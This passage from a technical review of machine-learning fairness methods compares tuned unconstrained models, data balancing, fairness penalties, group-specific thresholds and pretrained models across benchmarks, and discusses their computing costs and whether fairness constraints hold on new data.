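| Bank marketing, age | 89.7% | 89.7% | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| HHP, age | 86.0% | 86.4% | 0.397 | 0.389 |

The gap nearly disappeared on COMPAS but hardly changed on HHP, where it was largest. It therefore seems possible to improve fairness without losing accuracy, but the improvement may be small when the groups' outcomes actually differ.

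These results show how much tuning matters for fairness methods. When Islam and colleagues kept the best unconstrained network's settings and varied only how strongly they enforced fairness, they found no network on the Adult or Bank datasets that was fairer and at least as accurate on the validation data. Because the results are for fairness methods, they don't show that an unconstrained model is enough.

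The comparison also favored the fairness methods. Islam and colleagues chose each fairness method's network from ten times as many candidates, and they selected the unconstrained network for accuracy alone. Among the 96 unconstrained networks, they could have picked the fairest one with nearly the same accuracy, which might have closed part of the gap. The accuracy gain on COMPAS is also tiny, with about nine more people classified correctly in a test set of roughly 1,400.

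Islam and colleagues suggest that fairness penalties can improve accuracy by reducing overfitting, where a model learns accidental patterns in its training data. To test this on COMPAS, they turned off two standard protections against overfitting. The fairness-trained networks then beat the unconstrained ones on test data at every network size. This shows that a fairness penalty can substitute for ordinary regularization, but not that it improves a model that is already regularized.

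### Balancing the training data

Another simple approach is to balance the training data so that large groups don't dominate. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared this with the leading methods for raising worst-group accuracy. They balanced either the outcomes or the groups, by discarding records from the larger ones or giving more weight to records in the smaller ones.

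In this line of research, a "group" is often a combination of an attribute and an outcome, such as women with high incomes. Accuracy among women with high incomes is the true positive rate for women, so this version of worst-group accuracy is closer to equalized odds than the version Gardner and colleagues used.

Balancing such groups is also closely related to group-specific thresholds. The lender's data contain 60 repayers and 40 defaulters in A, and 40 repayers and 60 defaulters in B. To balance all four groups, the lender weights each record by one divided by the size of its group. A model trained on the weighted data accepts an applicant in A whose true probability of repaying is $\eta$ if

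$$\frac{\eta}{60}\ \ge\ \frac{1-\eta}{40},$$

which means $\eta\ge 0.6$. The same calculation for B gives $\eta\ge 0.4$. These are the best thresholds for demographic parity in the lender's case. In general, balancing moves each group's threshold to that group's own repayment rate, which need not give exact parity.

Idrissi and colleagues found that balancing the training data matched the best worst-group accuracy of the more complex methods, with faster training and no added settings to tune. They also found that group labels mattered more for choosing the final model than for training it, so a team with group labels for only a small validation set could still get much of the benefit.

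*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for support vector machines, discarding data to make groups equal in size can lower the error for the worst-off group when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. A support vector machine places its boundary according to the most extreme cases on each side. A larger group is likely to contain more of these cases, which gives it more influence over the boundary. Equal group sizes remove that advantage. The proof depends on this kind of boundary, so it may not explain why balancing helps other models.

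### Tuned image classifiers

Fairness methods may have more to gain on images than on census tables. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested this with a benchmark called NH-Fair. It covers seven image datasets:

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Wavy hair | Men and women |
| UTKFace | Gender | White and non-white people |
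| FairFace | One of seven ethnic categories | Men and women |
| Facet | Whether a face is visible | Men and women |
| HAM10000 | Whether a skin lesion is malignant | People under 60 and older people |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Whether a skin condition is malignant | Lighter and darker skin |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water and land backgrounds |

Tan and colleagues compared ordinary training with 13 alternatives, including resampling, Group DRO, adversarial methods and fairness penalties. They tuned every method separately on each dataset, including the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the model during training) and learning rate.

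They selected the models in two stages. First, they chose an unconstrained model for each dataset by looking at its accuracy in both groups. If $a_1^*$ and $a_2^*$ are the highest accuracies that any unconstrained model reached in each group, the chosen model is the one with the smallest distance

$$d=\sqrt{(a_1^*-a_1)^2+(a_2^*-a_2)^2}.$$

If the highest accuracies were 90% for women and 85% for men, a model with 89% and 84% would be preferable to one with 90% and 80%.

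Second, they compared each alternative with this baseline. If any alternatives improved accuracy in both groups, they chose the one with the smallest accuracy gap. If none did, they looked for one that improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group but lowered it for the other. If that failed too, they chose the one closest to the baseline among those that lowered accuracy in both groups.

The baseline was trained like an ordinary model, but Tan and colleagues used group labels to choose it. This fits the finding by Idrissi and colleagues that group labels matter most when choosing a model. A team that chooses its model by accuracy alone might not do as well.

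Most of the alternatives did not reliably beat this baseline. The exception was RandAugment, which applies random changes such as rotations and color shifts to the training images. On test data, it was classed as improving both groups on all seven datasets. The other 12 methods were classed that way in only 22 of 83 cases, and made both groups worse off in 39.

RandAugment is not a fairness method, and it mainly improved accuracy. Worst-group performance rose on six datasets and stayed the same on HAM10000. But the gap between groups narrowed only on Facet and Fitzpatrick17k, because the better-performing group gained more on the others. Tan and colleagues say the method consistently improves parity, but their accuracy gaps do not support this.

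Resampling also had mixed results. It raised worst-group performance on three of the seven datasets, by less than a point each time, while Group DRO raised it on two. Balancing the data therefore did about as well as a more complex method here too, but neither was reliably better than a tuned unconstrained model.

The statistical tests in the study are weaker evidence than the counts. Tan and colleagues ranked the methods on each dataset and tested whether their average ranks differed. With 13 entries and only seven datasets, two average ranks must differ by almost seven places to be significantly different at the usual 5% level. A fairness method could be moderately better than ordinary training without the test detecting it.

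Some fairness methods performed clearly better on the criteria they were designed to improve. The table gives equalized odds as a score out of 100, where 100 means no gap. AUC is the probability that a model gives a random malignant case a higher score than a random benign one. GapReg and MCDP penalize differences between groups during training, and OxonFair is a post-processing toolkit related to group-specific thresholds.

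| Method | CelebA accuracy | CelebA equalized odds | HAM10000 AUC | HAM10000 equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 86.6 | 81.9 | 88.4 | 86.8 |
| RandAugment | 86.7 | 81.7 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| GapReg | 85.6 | 93.9 | 85.0 | 98.2 |
| MCDP | 80.3 | 89.6 | 83.0 | 99.5 |
| OxonFair | 86.5 | 78.1 | 88.5 | 99.3 |

On CelebA, GapReg reduced the equalized odds gap by about two thirds and lost only one point of accuracy. Tan and colleagues selected every model, including the unconstrained one, by its accuracy in each group, so versions chosen for equalized odds might have done better on that measure.

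The near-perfect scores on HAM10000 are harder to interpret. About 86% of the lesions are benign, and a model that called nearly all of them benign would have almost no equalized odds gap. AUC would not reveal this problem, because it measures how well the model's scores rank patients and does not depend on the final decisions.

Tan and colleagues also found that the optimizer, its learning rate and the use of pretrained weights clearly affected both accuracy and fairness, while batch size and model depth mattered less. The best optimizer differed between datasets, so a study that uses the same optimizer for every method can accidentally favor some methods.

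Results on Waterbirds differed from those on the datasets of people. One method raised worst-group accuracy there from 84.2% to 89.1%, and many others improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds. Tan and colleagues suspect that the link between a bird and its background is easier to undo than differences between social groups, so a method may work less well on data about people than on Waterbirds.

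### Two earlier benchmarks

Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, had reached a similar conclusion about medical images. They tested 11 algorithms on ten datasets with three methods of selecting the final model. The leading fairness methods did not significantly improve on ordinary training, on data like the training data or on data from other sources. The selection method significantly affected fairness.

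In *FFB*, the Fair Fairness Benchmark, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) were more positive about fairness methods. They ran 45,079 experiments with in-processing methods on tables, images and text. Most methods reduced the gaps between groups, and a stronger fairness setting usually reduced them further, with some loss of accuracy. The best method overall was HSIC, a penalty on how strongly the predictions depend on the group. It worked particularly well on tables and less well on images. Adversarial debiasing was unstable and hard to control.

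These results are compatible with those of Tan and colleagues. Han and colleagues mainly tested whether the methods reduce differences in predictions between groups, such as the acceptance gap, and penalizing those differences naturally reduces them. Tan and colleagues prioritized accuracy within each group, which the same penalties often lower. They also criticize the earlier benchmark for tuning too little, which could make any of its methods look weaker than it is.

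Han and colleagues found that the accuracy five papers reported on the Adult dataset differed by up to 17 percentage points, far more than the usual difference between a fairness method and its baseline. They also tested unconstrained models on the standard datasets and found that some datasets had almost no gap between groups. On ACSMobility, acceptance rates differed by less than 0.2 percentage points for both sex and race, so matching a fairness method on demographic parity there is weak evidence that an ordinary model does as well.

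### Pretrained models

A pretrained model has already learned from other data, so a team may not need to train its own classifier. Tan and colleagues used several vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to classify the same photographs without further training. On UTKFace, Gemma 3 was 97.3% accurate with a gap of 0.9 points between racial groups, compared with 92.8% and 2.3 points for the tuned classifier. On CelebA, the most accurate vision-language model they reported, Llama 4 Scout, was about three points less accurate than the tuned classifier and had a slightly larger gap. On average, the larger of two Llama 3.2 models was more accurate than the smaller one but had a larger gap (11.1 points compared with 10.1). These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

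TabPFN is the best-known pretrained model for tabular data. Its developers trained it on millions of synthetic datasets generated from simulated chains of cause and effect. It reads a new dataset's labeled records as context and predicts the missing outcomes in one pass. In *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026) tested whether this training makes TabPFN fairer, since a model that has learned about causes might rely less on misleading correlations.

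TabPFN was usually more accurate than logistic regression, a random forest and a small neural network, but its effect on fairness was inconsistent. With 500 records from Adult, it had a smaller acceptance gap than the other models. On a heart disease dataset, it was 96% accurate, compared with 84% for logistic regression. However, its acceptance gap for one of the two protected attributes was larger, at 0.30 compared with 0.23. That dataset has only 303 records, so the gaps are imprecise.

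Liu and colleagues also simulated selection bias by removing 70% of the people in certain subgroups, such as women in the Adult dataset who worked long hours. TabPFN's average acceptance gap on Adult was 0.23 with the biased data and 0.16 with an unbiased sample of the same size, so pretraining did not make up for the missing people. For the random forest, which was equally accurate, the gaps were 0.16 and 0.12. The study did not include gradient boosting or any fairness method, so it doesn't show how TabPFN compares with the strongest alternatives.

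*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* instead builds fairness into the pretraining. Its method, FairTFM, picks a random column in each synthetic dataset to act as the protected attribute. One part of the model learns to predict the outcome and another learns to predict the protected attribute. A gradient reversal layer flips the training signal from the second part, so the shared part of the model learns to make the attribute hard to predict. The user of the finished model only has to specify which column to protect.

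Across 120 Folktables tasks, two recent unconstrained models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2, were the most accurate and among the least fair. FairTFM, a fairness method, had fairness gaps 32% to 75% smaller than TabPFN-2.5's and accuracy 2% to 11% lower, depending on the strength of the fairness setting.

Conventional fairness training sometimes did better still. On Alabama's ACSIncome data with age as the protected attribute, the reductions method gave better accuracy trade-offs than FairTFM on equalized odds and equal opportunity. With sex as the protected attribute, FairTFM matched or beat the reductions method on both criteria. The experiments did not test group-specific thresholds on TabPFN-2.5's scores. Theory suggests this would be the hardest baseline to beat, because those scores were among the most accurate available.

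Large language models can also classify tabular data if someone rewrites each record as a sentence. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight conventional fairness methods with eight ways of prompting GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Most of the prompts contained 16 labeled examples. Earlier researchers had proposed choosing or relabeling such examples to make the answers fairer. The six tasks came from Adult, COMPAS and a dataset on credit card defaults.

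The conventional methods were significantly fairer in 13 of 18 comparisons and significantly better at prediction in 20 of 24. Even the unconstrained conventional models were more accurate than the average prompting method on all six tasks and had smaller acceptance gaps on four. Using newer language models, including GPT-5, did not change the overall result on the Adult dataset.

Earlier studies had reported better results for prompting. Li and colleagues traced part of the difference to those studies' test sets, which had equal numbers of people from each group and with each outcome. When Li and colleagues switched from balanced Adult samples to ones with natural proportions, the average acceptance gap between men and women rose from 0.07 to 0.16.

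Fine-tuning language models on the full training data worked much better than prompting. The fine-tuned models predicted significantly better than the conventional methods in 9 of 24 comparisons, but were not significantly fairer in any of the 18 fairness comparisons.

In the same study, some fairness methods clearly beat unconstrained models. On COMPAS, with sex as the protected attribute, the unconstrained models had an average accuracy of 64.6% and an acceptance gap of 0.284. The pre-processing method by Xiao and colleagues, which changes some people's recorded group, cut the gap to 0.060 with an accuracy of 65.1%. Reject option classification did about as well, with a gap of 0.057 and an accuracy of 64.7%.

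## How much more do complex methods cost to train, tune and maintain?

The two fairness methods that did well on COMPAS need little compute to run. Many others take far longer to train than an ordinary model, and that extra time recurs with every setting a team tries and every time it retrains.

Researchers seldom report these costs. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review of methods that pursue both kinds of fairness, found only one study that systematically weighed the computation a method needs against its fairness and accuracy.

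### Fitting one model

The reductions method retrains the ordinary model on reweighted data in every round, as *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) describes. Ten rounds therefore take about as long as training ten ordinary models. Gardner and colleagues allowed up to 200 rounds.

Cruz and Hardt timed the method with gradient boosting, giving each job one CPU. On ACSIncome and ACSPublicCoverage, it took about ten times as long as gradient boosting alone. Across all their datasets, the reductions method and grid search took between ten and a hundred times as long. Group-specific thresholds added little time, most of it spent computing risk scores for the held-out records. Solving the linear program usually took a few seconds.

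A few slow methods accounted for most of the study's computing time. The median job took 10.3 minutes, but the average was 112 minutes, and the 11,000 models together used 20,526 CPU-hours. Jobs for the reductions method and grid search also got 64 GB of memory, while other jobs got at least 16 GB.

The table combines these results with more recent measurements. Each study used its own data and hardware, so only the rough sizes are comparable.

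| Method | Training time compared with its baseline | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Group-specific thresholds | Slightly longer | Cruz and Hardt |
| FairGBM | Slightly longer | Cruz and Hardt |
| Learning Fair Representations, correlation remover | Longer, but less than ten times | Cruz and Hardt |
| Reductions method, grid search | 10 to 100 times | Cruz and Hardt |
| LTDD, random changes to the group column | Almost the same | Xiao and colleagues |
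| MirrorFair, FairMask | About twice | Xiao and colleagues |
| Fair-SMOTE, FairGenerate | Dozens of times | Xiao and colleagues |
| Scores trained to suit thresholds | 1.2 to 1.7 times FairBayes | Sakata and Fukuchi |

The stage at which a method intervenes doesn't reliably indicate how much computation it needs. FairGBM is an in-processing method but avoids repeated training. The pre-processing methods Fair-SMOTE and FairGenerate are slow because they create new records. MirrorFair and FairMask each train one additional model, which roughly doubles the work.

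Jones, Hickey and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms*, compared 28 combinations of models and fairness methods and found similar differences on much smaller datasets. Ordinary models and pre-processing methods were the fastest, followed by neural networks with a fairness penalty. The reductions method with boosted trees took about 50 seconds or more on average, although no training set had more than 10,000 records. One constrained logistic regression sometimes got stuck on its constraint and ran for over 100 seconds. They did not test post-processing, so their timings don't cover threshold methods.

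### How run time grows with the data

Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2021), in *Through the Data Management Lens*, measured how running time scales for 18 versions of 13 fairness methods. They ran each on samples of the Adult dataset with 100 to 31,000 records, then on versions of the dataset with two to ten inputs. They subtracted the time an ordinary logistic regression took, leaving only the time each method added.

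Post-processing was generally the fastest approach, and its run time did not depend on the number of inputs. Two simple pre-processing methods were as fast or faster. One resamples the records until group and outcome are independent, and the other adjusts each input until its distribution looks similar in every group. More elaborate pre-processing scaled badly, and the run time of several methods appeared to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Methods that model cause and effect were especially slow because they have to identify the inputs through which group membership influences the outcome. In-processing methods were more sensitive to the number of records than to the number of inputs, though the difference was less clear.

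These tests were small. Ten inputs is few for a credit model, and ACSIncome has more than 50 times as many records as their largest sample. The main comparison also left out the reductions method.

Gardner and colleagues reported that run time for fairness methods increases linearly or quadratically with the number of records and inputs. They used only 499,350 of ACSIncome's 1.66 million records to keep the computing manageable. If run time grows quadratically with the number of records, the full dataset would take about 11 times as long as their sample.

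The totals from Cruz and Hardt also suggest that the time per model grows faster than the number of training records. Their models took about two minutes each on the medical survey and just over two hours each on the census tasks with four racial groups. The census tasks had roughly 35 times as many training records on average but took nearly 70 times as long. Differences between the tasks could explain some of this. By contrast, Xiao and colleagues say that the computation their own method needs grows only linearly with the number of records.

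### Searching for good settings

Slow training matters more when a team has to repeat it. If a team tries every combination of settings, the total computing time is roughly

$$n_{\text{model}}\times n_{\text{fair}}\times k\times c,$$

where $n_{\text{model}}$ is the number of settings for the underlying model, $n_{\text{fair}}$ is the number of fairness settings, $k$ is how many times longer the fairness method takes to train, and $c$ is the time to fit one ordinary model.

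Gardner and colleagues tried 100 settings for gradient boosting. Post-processing added no settings of its own, so it needed 100 runs. The reductions method added ten fairness settings (five limits for each of two criteria), which made 1,000 runs, and Learning Fair Representations added 25, which made 2,500. If each run of the reductions method took ten times as long as an ordinary fit, its search would take as long as fitting 10,000 ordinary models.

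A team can reduce the computation by tuning the ordinary model first and then varying only the fairness setting, as Jones and colleagues did. With the same numbers, that would take as much computation as training 200 ordinary models instead of 10,000. But this shortcut can miss good models, as Islam, Pan and Foulds found on the Adult and Bank datasets.

Some fairness settings are also hard to adjust. Jones and colleagues found that tightening the limit in the reductions method did not steadily improve fairness. Fairness peaked within a narrow range of settings and was low elsewhere, so a coarse search could miss that range.

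The largest reported difference in tuning cost comes from Gardner and colleagues. On ACSIncome, their largest dataset, about 12,000 configurations of XGBoost took one CPU-day, while 3,250 runs of a robust neural method took 58 GPU-days. That is about 7 seconds per run for XGBoost and 26 minutes for the robust method. At the cloud prices they assumed, $3.07 an hour for CPUs and $7.20 for GPUs, the two searches would cost about $74 and $10,000.

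The robust method does not enforce a fairness constraint, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much computation such constraints add. The hardware also differed, and a GPU-day is not equivalent to a CPU-day.

The number of configurations is also uncertain. The paper lists 1,944 combinations of settings for XGBoost and 12,544 for LightGBM, another gradient boosting method, so the figure of 12,000 may belong to LightGBM. If only 1,944 XGBoost configurations were run in a day, each took about 44 seconds, and the robust method would still be around 35 times slower per run.

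Tree ensembles may need little tuning on large datasets. On ACSIncome, XGBoost was 82.5% accurate with default settings, and the best result from the search was 82.4%. On German Credit, the search seemed to raise accuracy from 73% to 88%, but the test set had only 100 people, so the best of many configurations would score well partly by luck.

Tuning takes much more computing time for images. Tan and colleagues used over 10,000 hours on A100 GPUs, a type of data-center chip, to produce their benchmark, or roughly 100 hours for each combination of method and dataset. When computing time for tuning is limited, they recommend focusing on the settings that affected their results most, such as the optimizer.

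### Keeping a method working

If a lender later decides to allow a gap of 5 points instead of 2, thresholds let it keep the same model and recalculate the cut-offs, while most in-processing methods require it to train a new model. Sakata and Fukuchi, in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, timed this step separately and found that adjusting thresholds was substantially faster than retraining.

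Thresholding saves more compute for anyone who wants to see the whole frontier before choosing. On ACSIncome, Cruz and Hardt covered 39 levels of fairness violation by setting thresholds on a single trained model. Training the reductions method separately for each level would take about as much compute as training 390 ordinary models.

The reductions method is also awkward to deploy. Its final classifier is a random mixture of the intermediate models, so the system must store all of them to make predictions (*FIFA*, 2022). This is less practical for large neural networks. Grid search avoids the problem by producing a single deterministic model.

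A threshold procedure is easier to keep when the underlying model changes. One implementation of it works with any model that produces scores, whereas FairGBM works only with gradient boosting. Islam, Fariha and colleagues paired fairness methods with five types of model on the Adult dataset and found that results varied considerably with the model for pre-processing but only slightly for post-processing. A team that switches from logistic regression to a random forest may have to retune its pre-processing, but it can apply the same threshold procedure to the new scores.

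Usable code can also be hard to find. Jones and colleagues, at the credit data company Experian, considered only methods with good open-source code, clear documentation and reasonable speed. They excluded three methods in AI Fairness 360, a popular software library, because the available versions did not output a continuous score. Others, including Learning Fair Representations, lacked a single control for the strength of the fairness constraint or had code that was hard to use. Islam, Fariha and colleagues had to contact the original researchers to get some of the code they tested. A company that adopts such a method may have to maintain the code itself.

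Some post-processing methods require heavy computation. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) tested methods that rearrange recommendations so that different providers get a fair share of attention. One of them, FairRec, solves an integer program, an optimization problem with whole-number choices, and could not finish on one dataset within the time limit. Group-specific thresholds avoid this computation because each decision only requires comparing a score with a cut-off, sometimes with a random draw.

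### What thresholds require

Group-specific thresholds add work that training times don't include. The lender needs to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, so it has to collect that information, store it securely and handle applicants who decline to give it. The reductions method needs group labels for training but can produce a model that doesn't use them to make decisions.

Setting thresholds also requires records with known outcomes that the model has not trained on. This can require little extra data, because any tuned method needs held-out records to choose the best model, and a team can use the same records to set thresholds, as Cruz and Hardt did.

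For a small group, the number of held-out records matters more than the percentage of data held out. If a group has 100 future repayers in the held-out data and a true positive rate of 80%, the estimated rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points. With 10,000 repayers, the standard error falls to 0.4 points. Although the computing takes seconds, a lender could need years to collect thousands more outcomes from a small group.

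Thresholds take little effort, but that would not make up for a large loss of accuracy. Islam, Fariha and colleagues found post-processing 2–5% less accurate on average than other methods with the same fairness target, and they blamed its simplicity. But their equalized odds method started from yes-or-no decisions instead of risk scores, so it discarded the information that makes thresholds accurate, as in the counterexample by Woodworth and colleagues.

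### When computing cost matters

For many decisions about people, the difference in training time is trivial. Suppose a lender handles 100,000 applications a year and a complex method is 0.1 percentage points more accurate at the same level of fairness. The lender would make 100 more correct decisions a year, which could easily justify a few hundred extra CPU-hours. Even the $10,000 search costs much less than a lender would lose on a few bad mortgages.

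The extra computing matters more when models are large or need frequent retraining. If an ordinary model takes three hours to train, a method that takes ten times as long needs 30 hours and cannot finish overnight. If one training run takes 1,000 GPU-hours, ten rounds of the reductions method would take 10,000, about as much as the entire benchmark by Tan and colleagues.

When computing time is limited, a slower method also loses accuracy because a team can try fewer models. Cruz and Hardt avoided this by training equal numbers of models, so the reductions method got about ten times as much computing time as ordinary gradient boosting. With equal computing time, they could have trained only about five reductions models for every 50 ordinary ones.

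## Do the fairness constraints hold on new data?

A method that uses ten times the computing power to satisfy a fairness constraint can still satisfy it only on the training records. The gap between groups may be larger among new applicants for three main reasons. The method may have enforced an easier mathematical substitute for the constraint, the training records may have differed from the wider population by chance, or a flexible model may have memorized them. Setting a separate threshold for each group avoids the first problem but not always the other two.

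### Substitutes for the constraint

Demographic parity depends on how many people in each group score above a cut-off. A small change to the model usually leaves that number the same, but the number jumps when someone crosses the cut-off. Most training algorithms need a quantity that changes smoothly, so many in-processing methods replace the count with a smooth substitute.

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, used a covariance. Let $d_i$ be a person's signed distance from the model's decision boundary, which is positive for people the model accepts and negative for people it rejects. Let $z_i$ be 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else, with average $\bar z$. Training then has to satisfy

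$$\left|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (z_i-\bar z)\,d_i\right|\le c,$$

where $c$ is the chosen limit. For logistic regression and similar models, this constraint is convex, so training can find the best solution efficiently. The finished model also doesn't need the group label to make decisions.

If $p$ is the share of people with $z=1$, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the two groups' average distances. The method therefore equalizes average distances, which is not the same as equalizing acceptance rates. Suppose each group has 100 people:

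| Group | Accepted | Rejected | Average distance | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 people at +1 | 40 people at −1.5 | 0 | 60% |
| B | 20 people at +4 | 80 people at −1 | 0 | 20% |

The covariance is zero, but the acceptance gap is 40 points. Adding 1.2 to everyone's distance leaves group A's acceptance rate at 60% and raises B's to 100%. The gap is again 40 points, now in B's favor, and the covariance is still zero.

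Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg proved in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (2020) that this substitute always ignores the intercept, the constant that a model adds to every score. They also showed that it has little effect on flexible models. When they trained a flexible classifier on 1,000 records from Adult with little regularization, tightening the fairness limit did not change the actual acceptance gap. Such a model can satisfy the constraint by moving a few people's scores far from the decision boundary, which shifts the average score but hardly changes any decisions.

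In a comparison on six datasets, Lohaus and colleagues set the covariance constraint's limit to zero. On Adult and the Dutch census, the constraint left a reasonably small gap with a linear model but a larger one with a flexible model. On CelebA, it helped little with either model. They had chosen the other settings for accuracy alone, and choosing them partly for fairness improved the results.

Their own method, SearchFair, also trains with a substitute, but it then measures the real gap and adjusts the weight on the fairness penalty until that gap is close to zero. It reliably produced small gaps, but on Adult it did so by giving almost everyone the same answer, as did the other methods that reached parity. The shifted boundary that Fish and colleagues tested nearly reached parity on the same data and was clearly more accurate than a constant answer, though unlike SearchFair, it used each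 person's sex to make decisions.

Newer methods still rely on substitutes for the fairness measures themselves. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, trained small neural networks on ACSIncome data from Oklahoma. They required the average loss to be nearly equal for white and non-white people. The switching subgradient method met this requirement better than any other algorithm. But its score for differences in error rates, where lower is better, was 0.168 on test data, no better than the 0.155 of an unconstrained network. Kliachkin and colleagues suggest that the algorithm put low loss ahead of fairness, but this is hard to reconcile with how well it met the constraint. It seems likelier that average loss and error rates are only loosely connected.

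### Sampling error

A method that enforces the real constraint can still miss it by chance. Suppose a test set has 100 qualified people in one group and 1,000 in the other, and the model's true positive rate is exactly 0.7 in both. The 95% margin of error on the measured gap is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{100}+\frac{0.7\times0.3}{1000}}\approx0.09.$$

A perfectly fair model would therefore show a gap of about 4 points on average. If developers adjust a model until the gap in this sample is zero, the true gap will typically still be around 4 points.

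Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. Even with a million people in the larger group, the margin would still be about 0.09. The problem is worse for equalized odds because its violation is the largest of several gaps, so a chance error in any one of them can raise it.

In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) split five datasets at random into training and test sets, ten times each, and found that the same algorithm's fairness varied widely between splits. On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, the covariance method by Zafar and colleagues offered perhaps the best balance of accuracy and fairness, but its fairness also varied a lot. Each Adult test set had about 10,000 people, so much of that variation probably came from differences in the trained models rather than measurement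 error. Friedler and colleagues recommend reporting results from several splits, since a single one can make an unstable method look good.

### How much unfairness remains after averaging?

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, studied the same instability person by person. They drew 101 random resamples of the training data, trained a model on each and compared the predictions for every person in the test set. If $B_1$ of the $B$ models accept someone and $B_0$ reject them, the chance that two randomly chosen models agree is

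$$\text{self-consistency}=1-\frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}.$$

Self-consistency is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. With random forests on COMPAS, it was below 0.7 for about half of the test set. For nearly a quarter of the test set it was about 0.5, so those predictions depended almost entirely on which records happened to be in the training sample.

Cooper and colleagues then combined the models' predictions by vote, and gave no prediction for anyone on whom fewer than 87 of the 101 models agreed (a self-consistency below 0.75). In a second version, each vote came from an average of many models, which reduced disagreement and left fewer people without a prediction. The table shows the gaps between groups in percentage points. The COMPAS results are for logistic regression and the others for random forests.

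| Data | Error rate compared | Average single model | Vote | Vote of averaged models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, white and non-white | False positives | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Adult, men and women | False negatives | 6.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| New York mortgages, Hispanic and non-Hispanic | False negatives | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

They found small or statistically insignificant gaps on all but two tasks, one of which was Adult, and concluded that most benchmarks are close to fair before anyone applies a fairness method. If so, many published methods have been correcting gaps that were partly due to chance in a single training run.

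However, voting did not always shrink the gaps. It widened them on the mortgage data, and on COMPAS the single models already had a small average gap. The main benefit of voting is that it gives a developer a model with a predictable gap, whereas any single model's gap might be far from the average.

The conclusion also depends on what Cooper and colleagues measured. They compared error rates, which can be similar across groups even when acceptance rates differ widely. On COMPAS, they also combined all non-white people into one group. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* kept the racial groups separate and found an equalized odds gap of 0.296 for an ordinary gradient boosting model, even after excluding the smallest groups. That result came from one model on one split, so chance may explain some of the difference, but merging groups could also have hidden a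 real gap.

The figures for voting also leave out the people who got no prediction. With random forests on COMPAS, they would make up almost half of the test set. On Adult, the models would have been wrong about nearly 40% of the people left out, compared with 17% of everyone, and more of those left out were men. Someone still has to decide these cases, and the overall gap depends on those decisions.

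### Overfitting by flexible models

A flexible model can satisfy a fairness constraint by memorizing its training data. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) examined MinDiff, a training penalty in Google's TensorFlow software that aims for equal true positive rates. A network with no training errors has a true positive rate of 100% in every group, so the penalty is zero and has no further effect, even if the network makes very unequal errors on new data. In the study, smaller networks sometimes had lower error than larger ones when a fairness limit was in place, although the larger ones were more accurate without the limit.

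Demographic parity doesn't have this problem, because a perfect prediction reproduces any gap in the labels, so the penalty stays active. But a model can overfit demographic parity in other ways. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained neural networks on COMPAS with gender as the protected attribute. The acceptance gap was larger on test data than on training data with ordinary training and with all three fairness penalties they tried, especially when there were few training records. Some penalties slightly reduced the difference between the test and training gaps, while others made it up to twice as large as with ordinary training.

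They also derived an upper limit on this difference. If the groups have $n_0$ and $n_1$ training records, and the model's dependence on its training data stays the same, the limit is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n_0+2}+\frac{1}{n_1+2}.$$

For 1,000 records, the limit is about 2.7 times as high with a 900–100 split as with an even split. The actual difference may be well below the limit, but the formula shows why adding records from the larger group helps so little.

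One way to help fairness constraints hold on new data is to train the model on some records and enforce the constraint on others. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) proposed this and proved limits on the constraint violation that don't depend on the model's complexity. This may not be enough for large neural networks. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) found that optimizing fairness on a separate set still didn't produce fair results on test data. The networks overfitted the separate set too, and the smooth functions used in place of the fairness criteria approximated them poorly.

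The 2026 benchmark by Kliachkin and colleagues is more encouraging because the best constrained method kept its fairness advantage on test data. The score for differences in error rates worsened from training to test data for all six training methods, rising from 0.091 to 0.108 for the best constrained method and from 0.124 to 0.155 for the unconstrained one. The constrained method's error was 22.3%, compared with 20.9% without a constraint.

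Other measures were less stable. One constrained method scored 0.057 for sufficiency on the training data and 0.221 on the test data, far worse than the unconstrained network's 0.061. In a second experiment, with five marital-status groups in Virginia, a network trained with a fairness penalty met every limit on the training data but exceeded the limit for divorced people on the test data. Three algorithms that enforced the limits directly stayed within them.

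### Do simple thresholds hold up better?

Developers set group-specific thresholds using actual acceptance or error rates, so they don't need a substitute for those rates. The thresholds involve only one or two numbers per group, which leaves little room for overfitting if the developer sets them on records that weren't used to train the model. Cruz and Hardt did this with large census samples, but many practitioners have far less data and follow the default instructions of a software package.

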